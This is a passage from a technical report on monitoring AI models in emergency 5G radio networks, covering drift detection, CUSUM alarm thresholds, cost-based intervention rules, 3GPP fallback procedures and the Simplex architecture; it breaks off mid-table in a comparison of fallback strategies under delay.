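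*Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) describes a statistical way to answer such questions. Its example is a base station that chooses between two scheduling algorithms according to conditions. The method estimates a range for how long the queues would have been under the other algorithm, giving extra weight to past records from similar conditions. A standard method without this weighting could produce ranges that missed the true result. But the weighting needs records of the alternative in comparable conditions, and an operator that has rarely used its fixed plan in a fire will have few.

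### Service indicators

A model can predict accurately without improving service. In MediaTek's simulations for 3GPP, the AI outperformed the old measurement on SGCS, a measure of prediction accuracy, by more at 50 Hz than at 20 Hz, but throughput improved only at 20 Hz. Operators therefore also monitor users' experience, including data speeds, block errors and dropped calls.

A block error occurs when a chunk of data fails its built-in check and the receiver has to request it again. The block error rate responds quickly to interference, but base stations are commonly set to keep it at about 10% of first attempts. When interference grows, the base station switches to slower, more robust coding until the rate is back near 10%. The crew's video gets worse while the error rate looks normal, so an engineer has to check the error rate together with the coding and the data speed.

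Dropped calls are a more direct measure of harm, but they reveal a problem later. A crew with no signal also can't send reports, so it can look the same as a crew that isn't trying to call. Handsets can store records of failed calls and send them after reconnecting, which helps the investigation but is too late to help the crew.

Averages can hide a local failure. Suppose 40 handsets are in use and four are in the valley, where the SINR falls by 7.4 dB. The average over all 40 falls by only 0.74 dB, which ordinary movement could also cause. The engineer therefore needs figures for each crew, or for the worst-served handsets.

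A bad figure alone doesn't show what caused it either. 3GPP's *Monitoring of beam switches* recommends tracking how often phones switch beams successfully, because a low rate can indicate badly chosen beam settings. But switches can also fail because users are moving quickly. At the fire, a burnt cable or a burst of calls could lower the same indicators even if the AI works as well as before.

### Changes in the input data

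Software can detect a change of environment before anyone knows whether the model's outputs are wrong, by comparing recent inputs, such as signal strengths and rates of movement, with those in the training data. Huang and colleagues write that 3GPP has so far concentrated on checking outputs, and their simulation shows why this may not be enough.

In the simulation, AI on the phone compressed its CSI and AI at the base station rebuilt the precoder. One version of the model was trained on Urban Micro, 3GPP's standard scenario for low antennas among buildings, and another on Urban Macro, where antennas stand above the rooftops. When the researchers changed the environment from micro to macro, switching to the macro model improved the SGCS by about 10% compared with keeping the micro model. But the SGCS could rise after the change even if the network kept the micro model, because the macro channel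 was simpler.

A performance threshold alone can miss a change of environment. In a hypothetical case, a model scores 0.80 before the change and 0.84 after it, but a model suited to the new environment would score 0.92. An alarm set to sound below 0.75 would stay silent, as would one set to sound at any drop.

The harm in this example is modest, since the users are better off than before. But the old model now operates in conditions it was not trained for, and the engineer has no reason to check it because its score is rising. The 10% gain depends on choosing the right replacement, which Huang and colleagues say may require recognising the new environment from channel statistics. Their result is not extreme compared with the company simulations that Sun and colleagues summarise, in which using a CSI compression model in a different scenario reduced performance by between 1.7% and 31.6%, and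 a mismatch in speed reduced CSI prediction performance by between 2% and 77%.

Input monitoring has the opposite weakness to a performance threshold, because it can raise an alarm over a harmless change. A new handset model may report signal levels differently without making the AI's choices worse. Input monitoring can also miss concept drift entirely, as with the replaced antenna, where the inputs look familiar and only the outcomes change.

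### The model's own uncertainty

Many models attach a probability to each output. If those probabilities were reliable, an engineer could use them to detect a drop in performance without waiting for the outcomes. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications*, using a neural network that locates narrowband interference in simulated WiFi signals. The interference affected one of four slices of the channel, and the receiver could protect only a limited number of them. The model's probabilities for the unprotected slices should add up to the chance of missing the interference.

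The researchers compared this estimate with the actual misses. The model often underestimated the risk, particularly when the interference was ten times weaker than the wanted signal. Weak interference was harder to locate, but the model remained overconfident. A detector's confidence may therefore be least useful for faint signals. Zhou and colleagues also identify faint signals as a weak point of existing spectrum models.

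Conformal prediction corrects for this by using the model's record of past errors. Suppose the AI forecasts the interference that will reach the valley, and engineers have 99 earlier forecasts with the measured results. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th. If it is 6 dB, they turn each new forecast into a range of plus or minus 6 dB. The measured value will fall inside the range at least 95% of the time even if the model is poor, though the range will then be wide. For a forecast of -100 dBm, the top of the range is -94 dBm. At that level of interference, the valley's SINR would be 3 dB instead of 7 dB, so a cautious controller would plan for 3 dB.

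Su and colleagues needed the reverse. Their receiver could protect only so many slices, so the size of the range was fixed and the chance of a miss was the unknown. One of their estimates is:

estimated chance of a miss = (s₁ + s₂ + ... + s_N + q) / ((N + 1) × q)

N is the number of past cases with known answers. Each s is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so it is large when the model was badly wrong. q is the same score for the most likely unprotected slice. Suppose 1,000 past cases have an average score of 0.2, and a receiver protects three slices and leaves out one to which the model gives a probability of 1.8%. Then q is 4, and the estimated chance of a miss is 204 / 4,004, or 5.1%, nearly three times the model's estimate of 1.8%.

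In the experiments, the conformal estimates on average did not understate the risk in any setting, and with a suitable score they were about as accurate overall as the model's own estimates. But every test signal contained interference, so the experiments did not measure how often the detector misses interference altogether. The past cases and the test cases also came from the same simulated data.

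Simeone and colleagues explain that the guarantee requires new cases to come from the same population as the past ones, and drift breaks this condition. A range based on forecasts from last summer's grass fires may be much too narrow in a canyon. The 95% is also an average over all cases. If 2% of the forecasts are for valley crews, the method could be wrong about every one of those and still meet its target. Su and colleagues note that a guarantee for each input is generally impossible.

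An online version copes with drift by adjusting after each result:

λ_next = λ - η × (R - α)

The cut-off λ is the minimum confidence an outcome needs to be included in the range. R is the latest measured loss, α is the average loss that the operator will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. After a bad result λ falls, so the next range includes more outcomes and the controller acts more cautiously. Simeone and colleagues show this working in a 10,000-step simulation of beam selection. The method can keep the long-run average loss near its target under any kind of drift, as long as measurements keep arriving. But a long-run average gives a fire crew little assurance, because a 1% target allows 100 failures in 10,000 steps even if they all happen in the same ten minutes.

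### Why rare emergencies leave little to measure

All of these methods work best with plenty of results, and serious emergencies supply few. Suppose a detector has found the interference in each of n independent emergencies. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 - p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = -3.0. For small p, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so p is about 3/n.

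| Emergencies without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 emergencies with no misses. A single miss raises the requirement to about 475. A fire service with four large fires a year would need 75 years to reach 300. A hundred such services could reach it in nine months by pooling their records, but those records would cover different terrain, equipment and perhaps software.

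The events must also be independent. Three hundred handset reports from one fire share the same hills, transmitters and weather, so they may count as little more than one event. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever the model is retrained, because the retrained model may behave differently. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) describes network management schemes in which a loss of accuracy can automatically start retraining.

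When there are few emergencies, it also takes longer to discover that a model has got worse. If the miss rate jumps from 1% to 10%, there is still a 35% chance that the next ten emergencies pass without a miss.

### Test signals, drills and simulation

Engineers can quickly measure a detector's performance by injecting a known interfering signal and checking whether the detector reports it. This provides the ground truth that real interference lacks. Software can add recorded interference to the samples from a live receiver at almost no cost, but this does not test the antenna or the first stages of the receiver. A small transmitter tests the whole receiving chain, but it must not disrupt the crews' communications.

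Three hundred injections without a miss show a miss rate below 1% only for the kinds of signal injected, not for types of interference that nobody thought to include. Strong, familiar signals would make the detector look better than it is, so the tests should include plenty of weak ones. Five strengths and four locations make 20 combinations, and showing a miss rate below 1% in each takes about 6,000 injections without a miss. Software could run these in a little over four days at one a minute.

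Drills are more realistic, with actual radios, terrain and people talking at once. They can expose a handset that never sends its failure reports, or a screen whose averages hide the valley crew's problems. But even if drills closely resembled real fires, ten successful ones would only put an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Drills are useful for finding faults that engineers can fix, and organisers find more of these by choosing awkward locations than by repeating a routine exercise.

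Models can be tested on thousands of simulated fires, but the results depend on how well the simulator represents radio conditions. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, trained models for CSI feedback on data from one channel simulator and tested them on data from another. One simulator traces the paths of radio waves through a modelled place, and the other draws channels from statistical distributions. Performance dropped dramatically when models moved between the two, so a good score in one simulator is weak evidence that a model will work at a real fire.

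Many published scores were obtained without even that test. Gao and colleagues report that most current research trains and tests models on separate parts of a single dataset. Ray-tracing datasets leave out changes over time, statistical ones may simplify hardware and surroundings, and each measured dataset they examined lacked something, such as indoor or outdoor data. Simulation is still useful for comparing methods and finding conditions in which a model fails, especially if engineers try several simulators.

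Gao and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by briefly retraining the models on data from the new simulator. At a fire, the equivalent data would be measurements from the site, which engineers can collect only once the temporary cells are on the air and crews are already using them.

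## Deciding when a drop in performance calls for intervention

Once the temporary cells are on the air, someone has to decide how bad the measurements must be before an expert takes control from the AI. Suppose the AI forecasts the valley's SINR every minute and the handsets then measure it. While the model works normally, the shortfall (forecast minus measurement) averages 0 dB, with a standard deviation of 2 dB. The engineer needs a trigger that distinguishes this normal variation from a lasting error. The calculations below assume that the readings are independent and normally distributed.

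### Thresholds, persistence and hysteresis

The simplest trigger is a fixed threshold, which network management systems already use. Under 3GPP's *Threshold crossing notifications triggering for measurements that are not cumulative counters*, the system sends a notification at the end of each monitoring period if the measurement reached or crossed the threshold. With a 15-minute period, the notification can arrive almost 15 minutes after the crossing.

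With one-minute readings and a threshold of 4 dB, ordinary scatter causes a false alarm about every 44 minutes. Raising the threshold to 6.14 dB reduces this to about one every 15 hours, but the alarm then takes 52 minutes on average to sound if the model develops a lasting error of 2 dB.

A persistence rule requires several bad readings in a row, which allows a lower threshold. 5G phones use such a rule to decide when they have lost their connection. According to 3GPP's *Radio link failure related actions*, a phone starts a timer after a set number of consecutive "out-of-sync" indications (signs that the signal is too poor). The phone declares that the link has failed if the timer runs out before a set number of consecutive "in-sync" indications stops it.

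In the valley, an alarm that requires three consecutive readings above 2.5 dB goes off falsely about as rarely as one that requires a single reading above 6.14 dB, and it detects a 2 dB error in 24 minutes instead of 52. However, one good reading resets the count, and even a total failure takes three minutes to register.

The trigger also needs separate levels for leaving and resuming AI control, a gap that engineers call hysteresis. The phone's rule has one. The forum post telecomHall's *What is the 10% BLER target in LTE and NR?* gives the levels: the link is out of sync when 10% of control messages would fail, and in sync again only when the figure is down to 2%. Phones use the same idea to report a weak cell, in a rule that RF Wireless World's *5G NR Event A1 A2 A3 A4 A5 A6* reproduces:

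start reporting when M + H < T; stop when M - H > T

M is the measured signal, T the threshold and H the hysteresis. If T is -100 dBm and H is 2 dB, the phone starts reporting when M falls below -102 dBm and stops when M rises above -98 dBm.

At the fire, control might pass from the AI to the fixed plan when the AI's average shortfall over ten minutes exceeds 3 dB, and return only when that average falls below 1 dB. If both switches happened at 2 dB, an AI whose shortfall hovered around that level would repeatedly lose and regain control, and each change of channel plan could interrupt calls. The AI must keep forecasting in the background while the fixed plan runs, because otherwise there would be no readings to justify its return. Huang and colleagues describe the design of such margins for AI in fast-changing radio conditions as an open problem.

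### The cumulative-sum detector

A persistence rule discards information because it treats a reading just under the threshold the same as a perfect one. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector instead adds up small signs of trouble.

First divide each shortfall by its normal standard deviation of 2 dB to get a standardised reading x, so that x = 1 means 2 dB worse than forecast. Suppose the engineer wants to detect a lasting shift of δ standard deviations. For normally distributed readings, the logarithm of how much likelier a reading is with the shift than without it is:

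δx - δ²/2 = δ(x - δ/2)

These logarithms add up over independent readings. The evidence for a shift that began at a given minute is therefore proportional to the sum of (x - k) since that minute, where k = δ/2. Nobody knows when the shift began, so the detector uses whichever starting minute gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. The largest sum either extends the previous minute's largest sum or starts afresh, which gives a simple update:

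S_t = max(0, S_{t-1} + x_t - k), with an alarm when S_t > h

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that k = δ/2 gives the fastest average detection of a shift of size δ among charts with the same average time between false alarms. The common choice of k = 0.5 targets a shift of one standard deviation. With h = 5, a run of readings from the valley might look like this:

| Minute | Shortfall | x | S |
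|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 dB | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 dB | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 dB | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 dB | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.8 dB | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 3.6 dB | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 2.2 dB | 1.1 | 5.3 (alarm) |

No reading comes near 6.14 dB, and no three consecutive readings all exceed 2.5 dB, so neither of the simpler triggers would have activated.

While the model works, x - k averages -0.5 and S keeps returning to zero. After a shift of one standard deviation, x - k averages +0.5, so S should reach 5 in about ten minutes. A table published by the statistics software company SAS gives an average of 10.38 readings to detect that shift and 930.89 readings between false alarms. The next table compares the three triggers, all set to give a false alarm about every 930 minutes.

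| Trigger | Minutes to detect a 2 dB error | 4 dB error | 6 dB error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above 6.14 dB | 52 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| Three in a row above 2.5 dB | 24 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small, lasting errors much sooner than a plain threshold does, but it detects large ones slightly later. An operator can run both but will get more false alarms.

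One false alarm in 15 hours is tolerable for a single cell. Four temporary cells together produce one every four hours, and an operator that monitors each of 1,000 cells independently gets about one a minute. Raising h by 1 multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 and delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by two minutes. By extrapolation from the table, h must be about 12.3 to limit false alarms to one a day across 1,000 cells, and detection then takes 25 minutes.

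These figures are for a one-sided detector, which reacts only when readings get worse. A two-sided detector also reacts when they improve, so it might detect a change of environment that happens to raise the model's score. With the same k and h, it gives a false alarm every 465 minutes.

### How detectors behave on less tidy data

Real readings may not be independent or normally distributed. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, simulated a CUSUM detector for an AI that estimates the radio channel from reference signals. Their system hid a quarter of those signals from the AI and measured how well the AI reconstructed them.

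The researchers set each alarm threshold from 100 readings taken under normal conditions. The detector met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 test cases. Most failures occurred when the signal was strong, because large errors were more common in those cases than a normal distribution predicts. In the worst case, false alarms were five times as frequent as intended. Allowing for these large errors raised the number of cases that met the target to 128, and doubling the number of calibration readings raised it to all 135, but detection became slower.

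Collecting 200 calibration readings at one a minute takes more than three hours, and the model must work properly throughout. Crews at a new fire may not have that long a period of reliable operation. Most of the simulated readings also came from newly placed users, and Darabi and colleagues did not test how well the detector works on successive readings from the same user, which are not independent.

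Comparing the AI directly with a conventional method was faster than using the CUSUM detector. When the simulated environment changed, a selector that scored both methods on the same hidden signals usually switched to the better one within one reading. The CUSUM detector took between 2 and 36 readings and did not consistently detect one of the harmful changes. The selector did better partly because an error in the estimated background noise affects both scores equally and cancels out.

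Small samples can also trigger false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five drift detectors for 30 simulated days on census records whose distribution never changed. The population stability index, which is widely used in industry, raised a false alarm every day with daily batches of 50 records. It raised false alarms on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200, and on none with batches of 300. Another detector gave hardly any false alarms but also missed almost all the drift that Singh later added. A radio cell serving four handsets has the same shortage of readings, though Singh's experiment did not use radio data.

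### Weighing false alarms against missed failures

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the model's performance has really degraded. Intervening when the model is fine costs C_false, and leaving a degraded model in control costs C_miss. The expected cost of intervening is (1 - p) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Intervening is cheaper when:

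p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a needless switch to the fixed plan loses 10 crew-minutes of contact and leaving a degraded model in control loses 90, the engineer should switch when the probability of degradation exceeds 10%. The second figure, C_miss, should include only harm that switching would prevent. If the fixed plan serves the valley just as badly, or the switch comes too late, C_miss is small and the engineer needs stronger evidence.

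An alarm from a good detector may still leave p below 10%. Suppose that 1 one-minute interval in 1,000 is degraded, and that the detector raises an alarm in 95% of degraded intervals and 1% of healthy ones. In 100,000 intervals:

| | Intervals | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 100 | 95 |
| Healthy | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. The detector is right about most intervals, but healthy intervals are so common that a 1% error rate on them produces far more false alarms than real ones. With the costs above, a single alarm does not quite justify the switch.

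When Darabi and colleagues' detector judged each reading separately, it raised an alarm for 82% of readings in harmful conditions and 9% in benign ones. Its threshold had been set to give 5% false alarms in a familiar environment. If only 1 reading in 1,000 came from harmful conditions, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

If a second, independent detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability of degradation rises from 9% to 90%. A repeat reading from the same handsets a minute later adds much less evidence, because whatever could have caused a false alarm the first time may still be present.

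The probability that an alarm is real also depends on recent events. If crews have moved into unfamiliar terrain and 1 interval in 50 is now degraded, the same single alarm is real 66% of the time. A trigger that accounts for such events can justify switching at once.

### Graded responses

An alarm too weak to justify switching off the AI can still justify a milder response. If collecting extra measurements takes the equivalent of one crew-minute and would prevent the same 90 crew-minutes of harm, it is justified under the cost rule whenever p exceeds about 1.1%. Operators can therefore set lower thresholds for milder responses. Here is one possible scheme for the second cell, using run lengths from the SAS table.

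| Response | Threshold | False trigger about every | Minutes to detect a 2 dB error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the engineer and collect more data | S > 3 | 2 hours | 6.4 |
| Restrict the AI, for example by blocking power increases | S > 5 | 15.5 hours | 10.4 |
| Revert to the fixed plan | S > 6 | 43 hours | 12.4 |

For a 6 dB error, the system would reach all three steps within about three minutes, so the milder steps hardly delay the response to a severe failure.

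The warning stage is a good time to look for the cause. *Position Paper* (2025), on AI for the radio link between phones and base stations, proposes that devices send extra monitoring data only when performance changes abruptly. It also recommends finding out which component is at fault before choosing a remedy, such as retraining part of the model, switching to a smaller one or turning the AI off. The model may also be working properly while the signal is weak. If a damaged antenna is the cause, the engineer should send a technician, because reverting to the fixed plan won't repair it.

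Retraining the live model is a risky response. In Darabi and colleagues' simulations, 200 steps of extra training on live data multiplied the AI's error by between 1.2 and 5.4. A test on fresh measurements limited the damage by rejecting 91 of 147 attempted updates. An operator that lets an alarm start retraining automatically needs a similar test before the new version takes control.

It makes sense to call an expert engineer when the system restricts the AI, and earlier if the cause is unclear. A call causes little disruption compared with changing every crew's channel, and the engineer may need several minutes to get to a screen. If the system calls only after the fixed plan has failed, the crews will have poor service for the engineer's whole response time.

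### Who should set the thresholds

The British takeover proposal does not specify its benchmarks, and the standards leave much of the work to operators. *Towards AI-Native RAN* (2025), written from an operator's perspective, found that 3GPP's framework still lacked the operational drift detection that commercial use requires. According to 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, the network already configures the quality thresholds that phones use to detect ordinary loss of signal.

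The cost rule suggests that emergency services should set C_miss and help to set C_false, because they know best how much harm a lost call or a minute without radio could cause. The operator's engineers can then use local measurements to turn those costs into values of k and h. A supplier can provide test results but should not set the thresholds, because it has a commercial interest in keeping its product switched on. The engineers on duty should not set them alone either, because they deal with every false alarm while the crews suffer from the missed failures.

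Operators should agree on alarm thresholds before an incident. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on medical risk models. At one setting, the monitor caught 40 of 48 artificial shifts but raised 27 false alarms. A higher threshold eliminated the false alarms in one group of patients but would have left a degraded model scoring patients for longer. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold. It advises choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, calibrating on data from the place of use and recalibrating when the population changes. Temporary radio cells would therefore need recalibration at each new fire.

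In Darabi and colleagues' design, the non-real-time controller sets the alarm threshold and the size of shift worth detecting, and a faster controller applies them. The non-real-time controller works slowly enough to give people time to review both settings.

### When the monitoring data is wrong

A trigger that works as designed can still cause the wrong intervention if its data are wrong. Suppose one of the four handsets in the valley has a broken antenna and measures SINR 20 dB too low. The average shortfall rises by 5 dB, or 2.5 standard deviations, and CUSUM raises an alarm in about three minutes, although the AI did not cause the shortfall. Using the median of the four readings would largely remove this effect, but it would also hide a real problem that affects only one handset, so the system should flag the odd reading for a separate check.

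An inaccurate estimate of background noise can also hide a failure. Darabi and colleagues' detector subtracts such an estimate from its readings. When they set the estimate 1 dB too low, the smallest error increase that the detector could find rose from about 1.2 times the normal level to 2 times. At 3 dB too low, it was more than 3 times. A large enough overestimate prevented detection. Interference can corrupt the noise estimate, so the detector may become less reliable in the same conditions that harm the crews.

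Accurate data can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. In one set of simulations, the selector chose between the AI and the conventional method based on which had the smaller average error in its channel estimate. Between 33% and 39% of data blocks failed, compared with 16% to 17% with the conventional method alone. The AI's errors were smaller overall but disrupted reception more. Scoring the errors that affect reception most lowered the failure rate to 19% to 20%, still slightly higher than without the AI.

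Someone may also falsify the monitoring data. Kumar (2026) points out in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* that false data can make a network issue a command that is authentic but wrong. Checking that the command is genuine does not detect this error. At the fire, readings that make performance look worse than it is could force the crews off a good channel plan, and readings that make it look better could keep a failing AI in control.

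5G protects its connection-control messages against tampering, but Kumar notes that this protection does not cover the lower protocol layers, where phones send their channel reports. Even full protection would not stop a stolen or compromised handset from sending false readings under its own identity. Comparing its reports with those of nearby handsets and with the base station's measurements makes this deception harder, though a jammer could still produce interference that every honest device reports.

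An attacker or the fire can also stop the reports from arriving. If the detector treats missing readings as normal, S falls by 0.5 each minute and the cell appears to be recovering. Kumar therefore lists monitoring failure as a reason to leave AI control, and proposes that each device be able to leave on its own after a timeout. Blocking the reports can then deprive the crews of the AI's help, but it cannot keep a failing model in control.

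## Automatic fallback before an expert can act

A timeout can end the AI's control even if nobody is watching, but something else then has to supply the radios' settings. If an engineer takes two minutes to respond, a 5G cell with half-millisecond time slots has to schedule 240,000 of them in that time. For functions this fast, the first response has to be automatic, and engineers have to prepare it in advance.

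### A scheduler that reverts to its most robust rate

Choosing a transmission rate is a small example. In each slot, the base station's scheduler decides how many bits to put into each radio symbol. A faster rate carries more data but needs a cleaner signal, because it leaves the handset less redundancy for correcting errors. An AI could predict the fastest rate each handset can receive, and the scheduler could revert to the most robust rate when those predictions become unreliable.

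One of 5G's standard tables runs from 0.234 to 5.55 bits per symbol. Information theory gives the lowest SINR at which a rate of b bits per symbol could work with ideal equipment:

minimum SINR = 2^b - 1

This is about 0.18 (-7.5 dB) for the slowest rate and 46 (16.6 dB) for the fastest. Real receivers need somewhat more, but the valley crew could still receive the slowest rate at -0.4 dB.

Using the slowest rate reduces the cell's capacity. If a temporary cell sends 7.5 million data symbols a second, the slowest rate gives it about 1.8 megabits a second. That is enough for dozens of voice calls but not for one video feed at 3 megabits a second, so the scheduler must also put voice first. Each message takes up to 24 times as long to send, so the cell transmits more of the time and interferes more with its neighbours.

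A milder fallback is outer-loop link adaptation, the conventional method, which raises the rate slightly after each block that arrives intact and lowers it after each failure. To hold failures at 10%, each downward step must be nine times as large as each upward one, because successes are nine times as common. *The AI Telco Engineer* (2026) used simulated signal histories to compare this method with algorithms written by AI agents. The best algorithm carried over 3% more data in the same spectrum than the conventional method, while another did slightly worse. Because the difference is so small, a scheduler loses little by dropping to the most robust rate at once and letting the outer loop raise it again.

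### Five kinds of fallback

Reverting to a conventional method is one of five common responses. The right one depends on what went wrong.

| Response | Safe when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another model | engineers have tested that model in the new conditions | nobody has identified the new conditions |
| Return to an earlier version | the trouble began with an update | the environment has changed |
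| Use a non-AI method | it has enough capacity and works in current conditions | it relies on the same bad data as the AI |
| Freeze the settings | they still work and conditions change slowly | the AI's last change caused the harm |
| Stop transmitting | the main danger is interference to someone else | crews depend on the transmitter |

Switching models requires knowing which models exist. Sun and colleagues give the example of a phone with three beam-prediction models, for speeds of 3, 60 and 120 km/h. If the phone reports only that it can predict beams, the network has no basis for choosing between them. Giving each model its own identifier would help, but it adds complications, such as whether the identifiers should be global or local.

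Freezing the settings is useful mainly for the seconds it takes to load a better fallback. If signal power falls with the 3.5th power of distance, a crew that walks from 500 to 700 metres away loses about 5 dB of signal in under four minutes. If the AI has just raised the second cell's power tenfold, freezing the settings preserves that increase and leaves the valley at -0.4 dB.

Turning the second cell off would restore the valley to 10 dB but disconnect the crew behind the ridge. Shutdown makes more sense when the priority is protecting another user, such as naval radar in the US 3.5 GHz band.

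### 3GPP's life-cycle control

3GPP has standardised part of this process for AI in 5G. Its vocabulary comes from a Release 18 study, 3GPP's *TR 38.843 V1.2.0* (2023). Deactivation disables a model for a particular feature, and switching replaces the active model with another. Fallback, in 3GPP's usage, generally means returning to the conventional procedure. For a model that runs on a phone, the Release 19 sequence is:

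1. The phone tells the network which AI functions it supports, and the network configures them.
2. The phone reports which functions it can use in the current conditions. It activates those with periodic reports by itself, and the network triggers the others.
3. The base station starts performance monitoring and makes decisions from the results.
4. If an active function stops being applicable, the phone tells the base station but does not turn the function off by itself.
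5. The base station should then deactivate or release the function.

The last step is a recommendation because it uses the word "should"; 3GPP uses "shall" for requirements. The Release 18 study had considered giving phones more freedom, including letting them make decisions without reporting them.

Huang and colleagues propose dividing the decisions by speed. A controller in the radio network would choose whether to keep the model, deactivate it, switch to another or fall back temporarily. If the problem persisted, the controller would alert a slower management system, which could replace or retrain the model.

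| Release | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | completed study | vocabulary, possible uses, who could make each decision |
| 19 | core radio work finished in 2025 | beam management, prediction of the radio channel, positioning |
| 20 | due to continue through 2027 | compression of channel reports by paired models |

3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026) includes a procedure for pairing the two Release 20 models, one on the phone and one at the base station. The models have to change together because the base station's model may incorrectly decode reports from a phone model it was not trained with.

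None of this sets a deadline for switching or fallback, and Kumar found no maximum time for either in the work descriptions for Releases 19 and 20. The Release 18 study listed the delay "from model failure to action" as a way to compare monitoring methods, according to 3GPP's *Moderator summary #1 on AI/ML for 6GR* (2025). A draft from the group that writes performance requirements, 3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025), says only that limits on delay and interruption can be considered. But it keeps the existing requirements for conventional radio-management procedures in force while the AI runs, which gives manufacturers a reason to maintain those procedures.

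For 6G, Lin (2026) proposes in *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* that every AI function have a fallback attached before the network activates it. The configuration would specify the conventional settings, the triggers, the timing of the change and the conditions for returning to AI. Timing matters when the phone and the base station must change together. For example, an AI receiver might let the base station send fewer reference signals. If the AI becomes unreliable and only the base station returns to the full set, the phone will mistake some reference signals for data. Lin would send the detailed configuration in advance and use short commands for the change itself, because the detailed messages are too slow for frequent adaptation. Kumar notes that 5G already changes a phone's serving cell this way.

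### A fast switch on a working 5G network

Switching can be very fast when both methods run in the base station. Neasamoni Santhi, Villa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ARCHES* on a private indoor 5G network. Their base station ran an AI method and a conventional method side by side to estimate the radio channel, and a small program chose which result to use. Collecting the data, deciding and switching took about 140 microseconds in total. Each change took effect at the start of a slot, and the researchers saw no sign of corrupted data.

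The base station used the conventional method at start-up and whenever the program that chose between methods failed, so basic service never depended on the AI or that program. Running only one method at a time would save energy, but switching would take at least one slot longer.

The experiment tested switching between the AI and the conventional method, but not whether the system could recognise a failing AI. The AI gave higher throughput than the conventional method both with interference (by 7%) and without it (by 5%), and the system chose the conventional method in good conditions to save power. The test also used a single phone with a clear line of sight to the base station, which is much easier than serving many crews moving through a canyon.

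### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a standard design, the Simplex architecture, for using a complex controller that they cannot fully verify. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha and cites later uses in aircraft and spacecraft. The complex controller normally runs the system, but a monitor hands control to a simple, trusted controller when the system's state approaches a safety boundary. The safety case rests on the monitor and the trusted controller, so engineers do not have to prove that the complex one is correct.

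The boundary surrounds the states from which the trusted controller can still recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two examples in which neural networks controlled a balancing pendulum and a rover. They calculated the pendulum's recoverable states from its physics. The rover's possible hazards were harder to put into equations, so they used a safety envelope, a boundary that can set limits on speed and distance from obstacles. In both examples, the trusted controller helped prevent faults caused by the neural network. It ran in an isolated part of the same chip, which protected it if the AI's software crashed, came under attack or produced its results too late.

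The monitor has to act before the system reaches the boundary, because conditions can get worse while it reacts:

safety margin = fastest possible deterioration × reaction time

Suppose the operator wants to keep the valley's SINR above 0 dB and lets the AI double the second cell's power at most once a minute. Each doubling can lower the valley's SINR by up to 3 dB. If measuring and switching take two minutes, the fixed plan has to take over when the SINR falls to 6 dB. The valley gets 7 dB under the fixed plan, so the AI can lower it by only 1 dB before the fallback. Halving the reaction time raises that margin to 4 dB.

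Slow measurements therefore limit what the AI can do safely. *Data-Driven Adaptive Resource Allocation for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications* (2026) describes a controller that moves traffic between two 5G links. Because it gets radio readings once a second, it mainly helps with sustained problems and misses very short fades.

A better backup also lets the AI act more freely. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) prepared several trusted controllers to keep mobile robots on a path, and switched between them to enlarge the safe region. At the fire, engineers could similarly prepare several fixed plans for different crew positions.

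Simplex suits radio less well than it suits balancing a pole. A trusted controller can bring a tilted pole upright because engineers know how the pole moves. No channel plan can guarantee reception behind a ridge, or when an unknown transmitter appears. Engineers can give firmer guarantees about interference from their own cells, because they control the power of those cells.

### How delay weakens a fallback

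Kumar's September 2026 simulation measured how much of a corrective command's benefit is lost when it arrives late. It began with a trusted controller and 150 candidate replacements, all trained by reinforcement learning. Kumar deliberately included candidates of widely varying quality. Each run activated one candidate at the moment the simulated environment changed, and Kumar tested each candidate with 20 different sets of random noise.

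The simulation compared three strategies. Immediate cutover gave the candidate full control and left it there. Threshold rollback returned control to the trusted controller if performance crossed a limit. Gradual blending combined the actions of both controllers and reduced the candidate's share when the system showed signs of instability. Kumar then delayed the corrective commands by 0 to 40 control steps. Immediate cutover has no corrective command, so the delay did not affect it.

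The table gives the mean service deficit, which is the shortfall from the promised service added up over the period after the change.

| Added delay | Immediate cutover | Threshold rollback | Gradual blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.02 | 20.53 | 7.57 |
| 5 steps | 47.02 | 46.29 | 34.97 |

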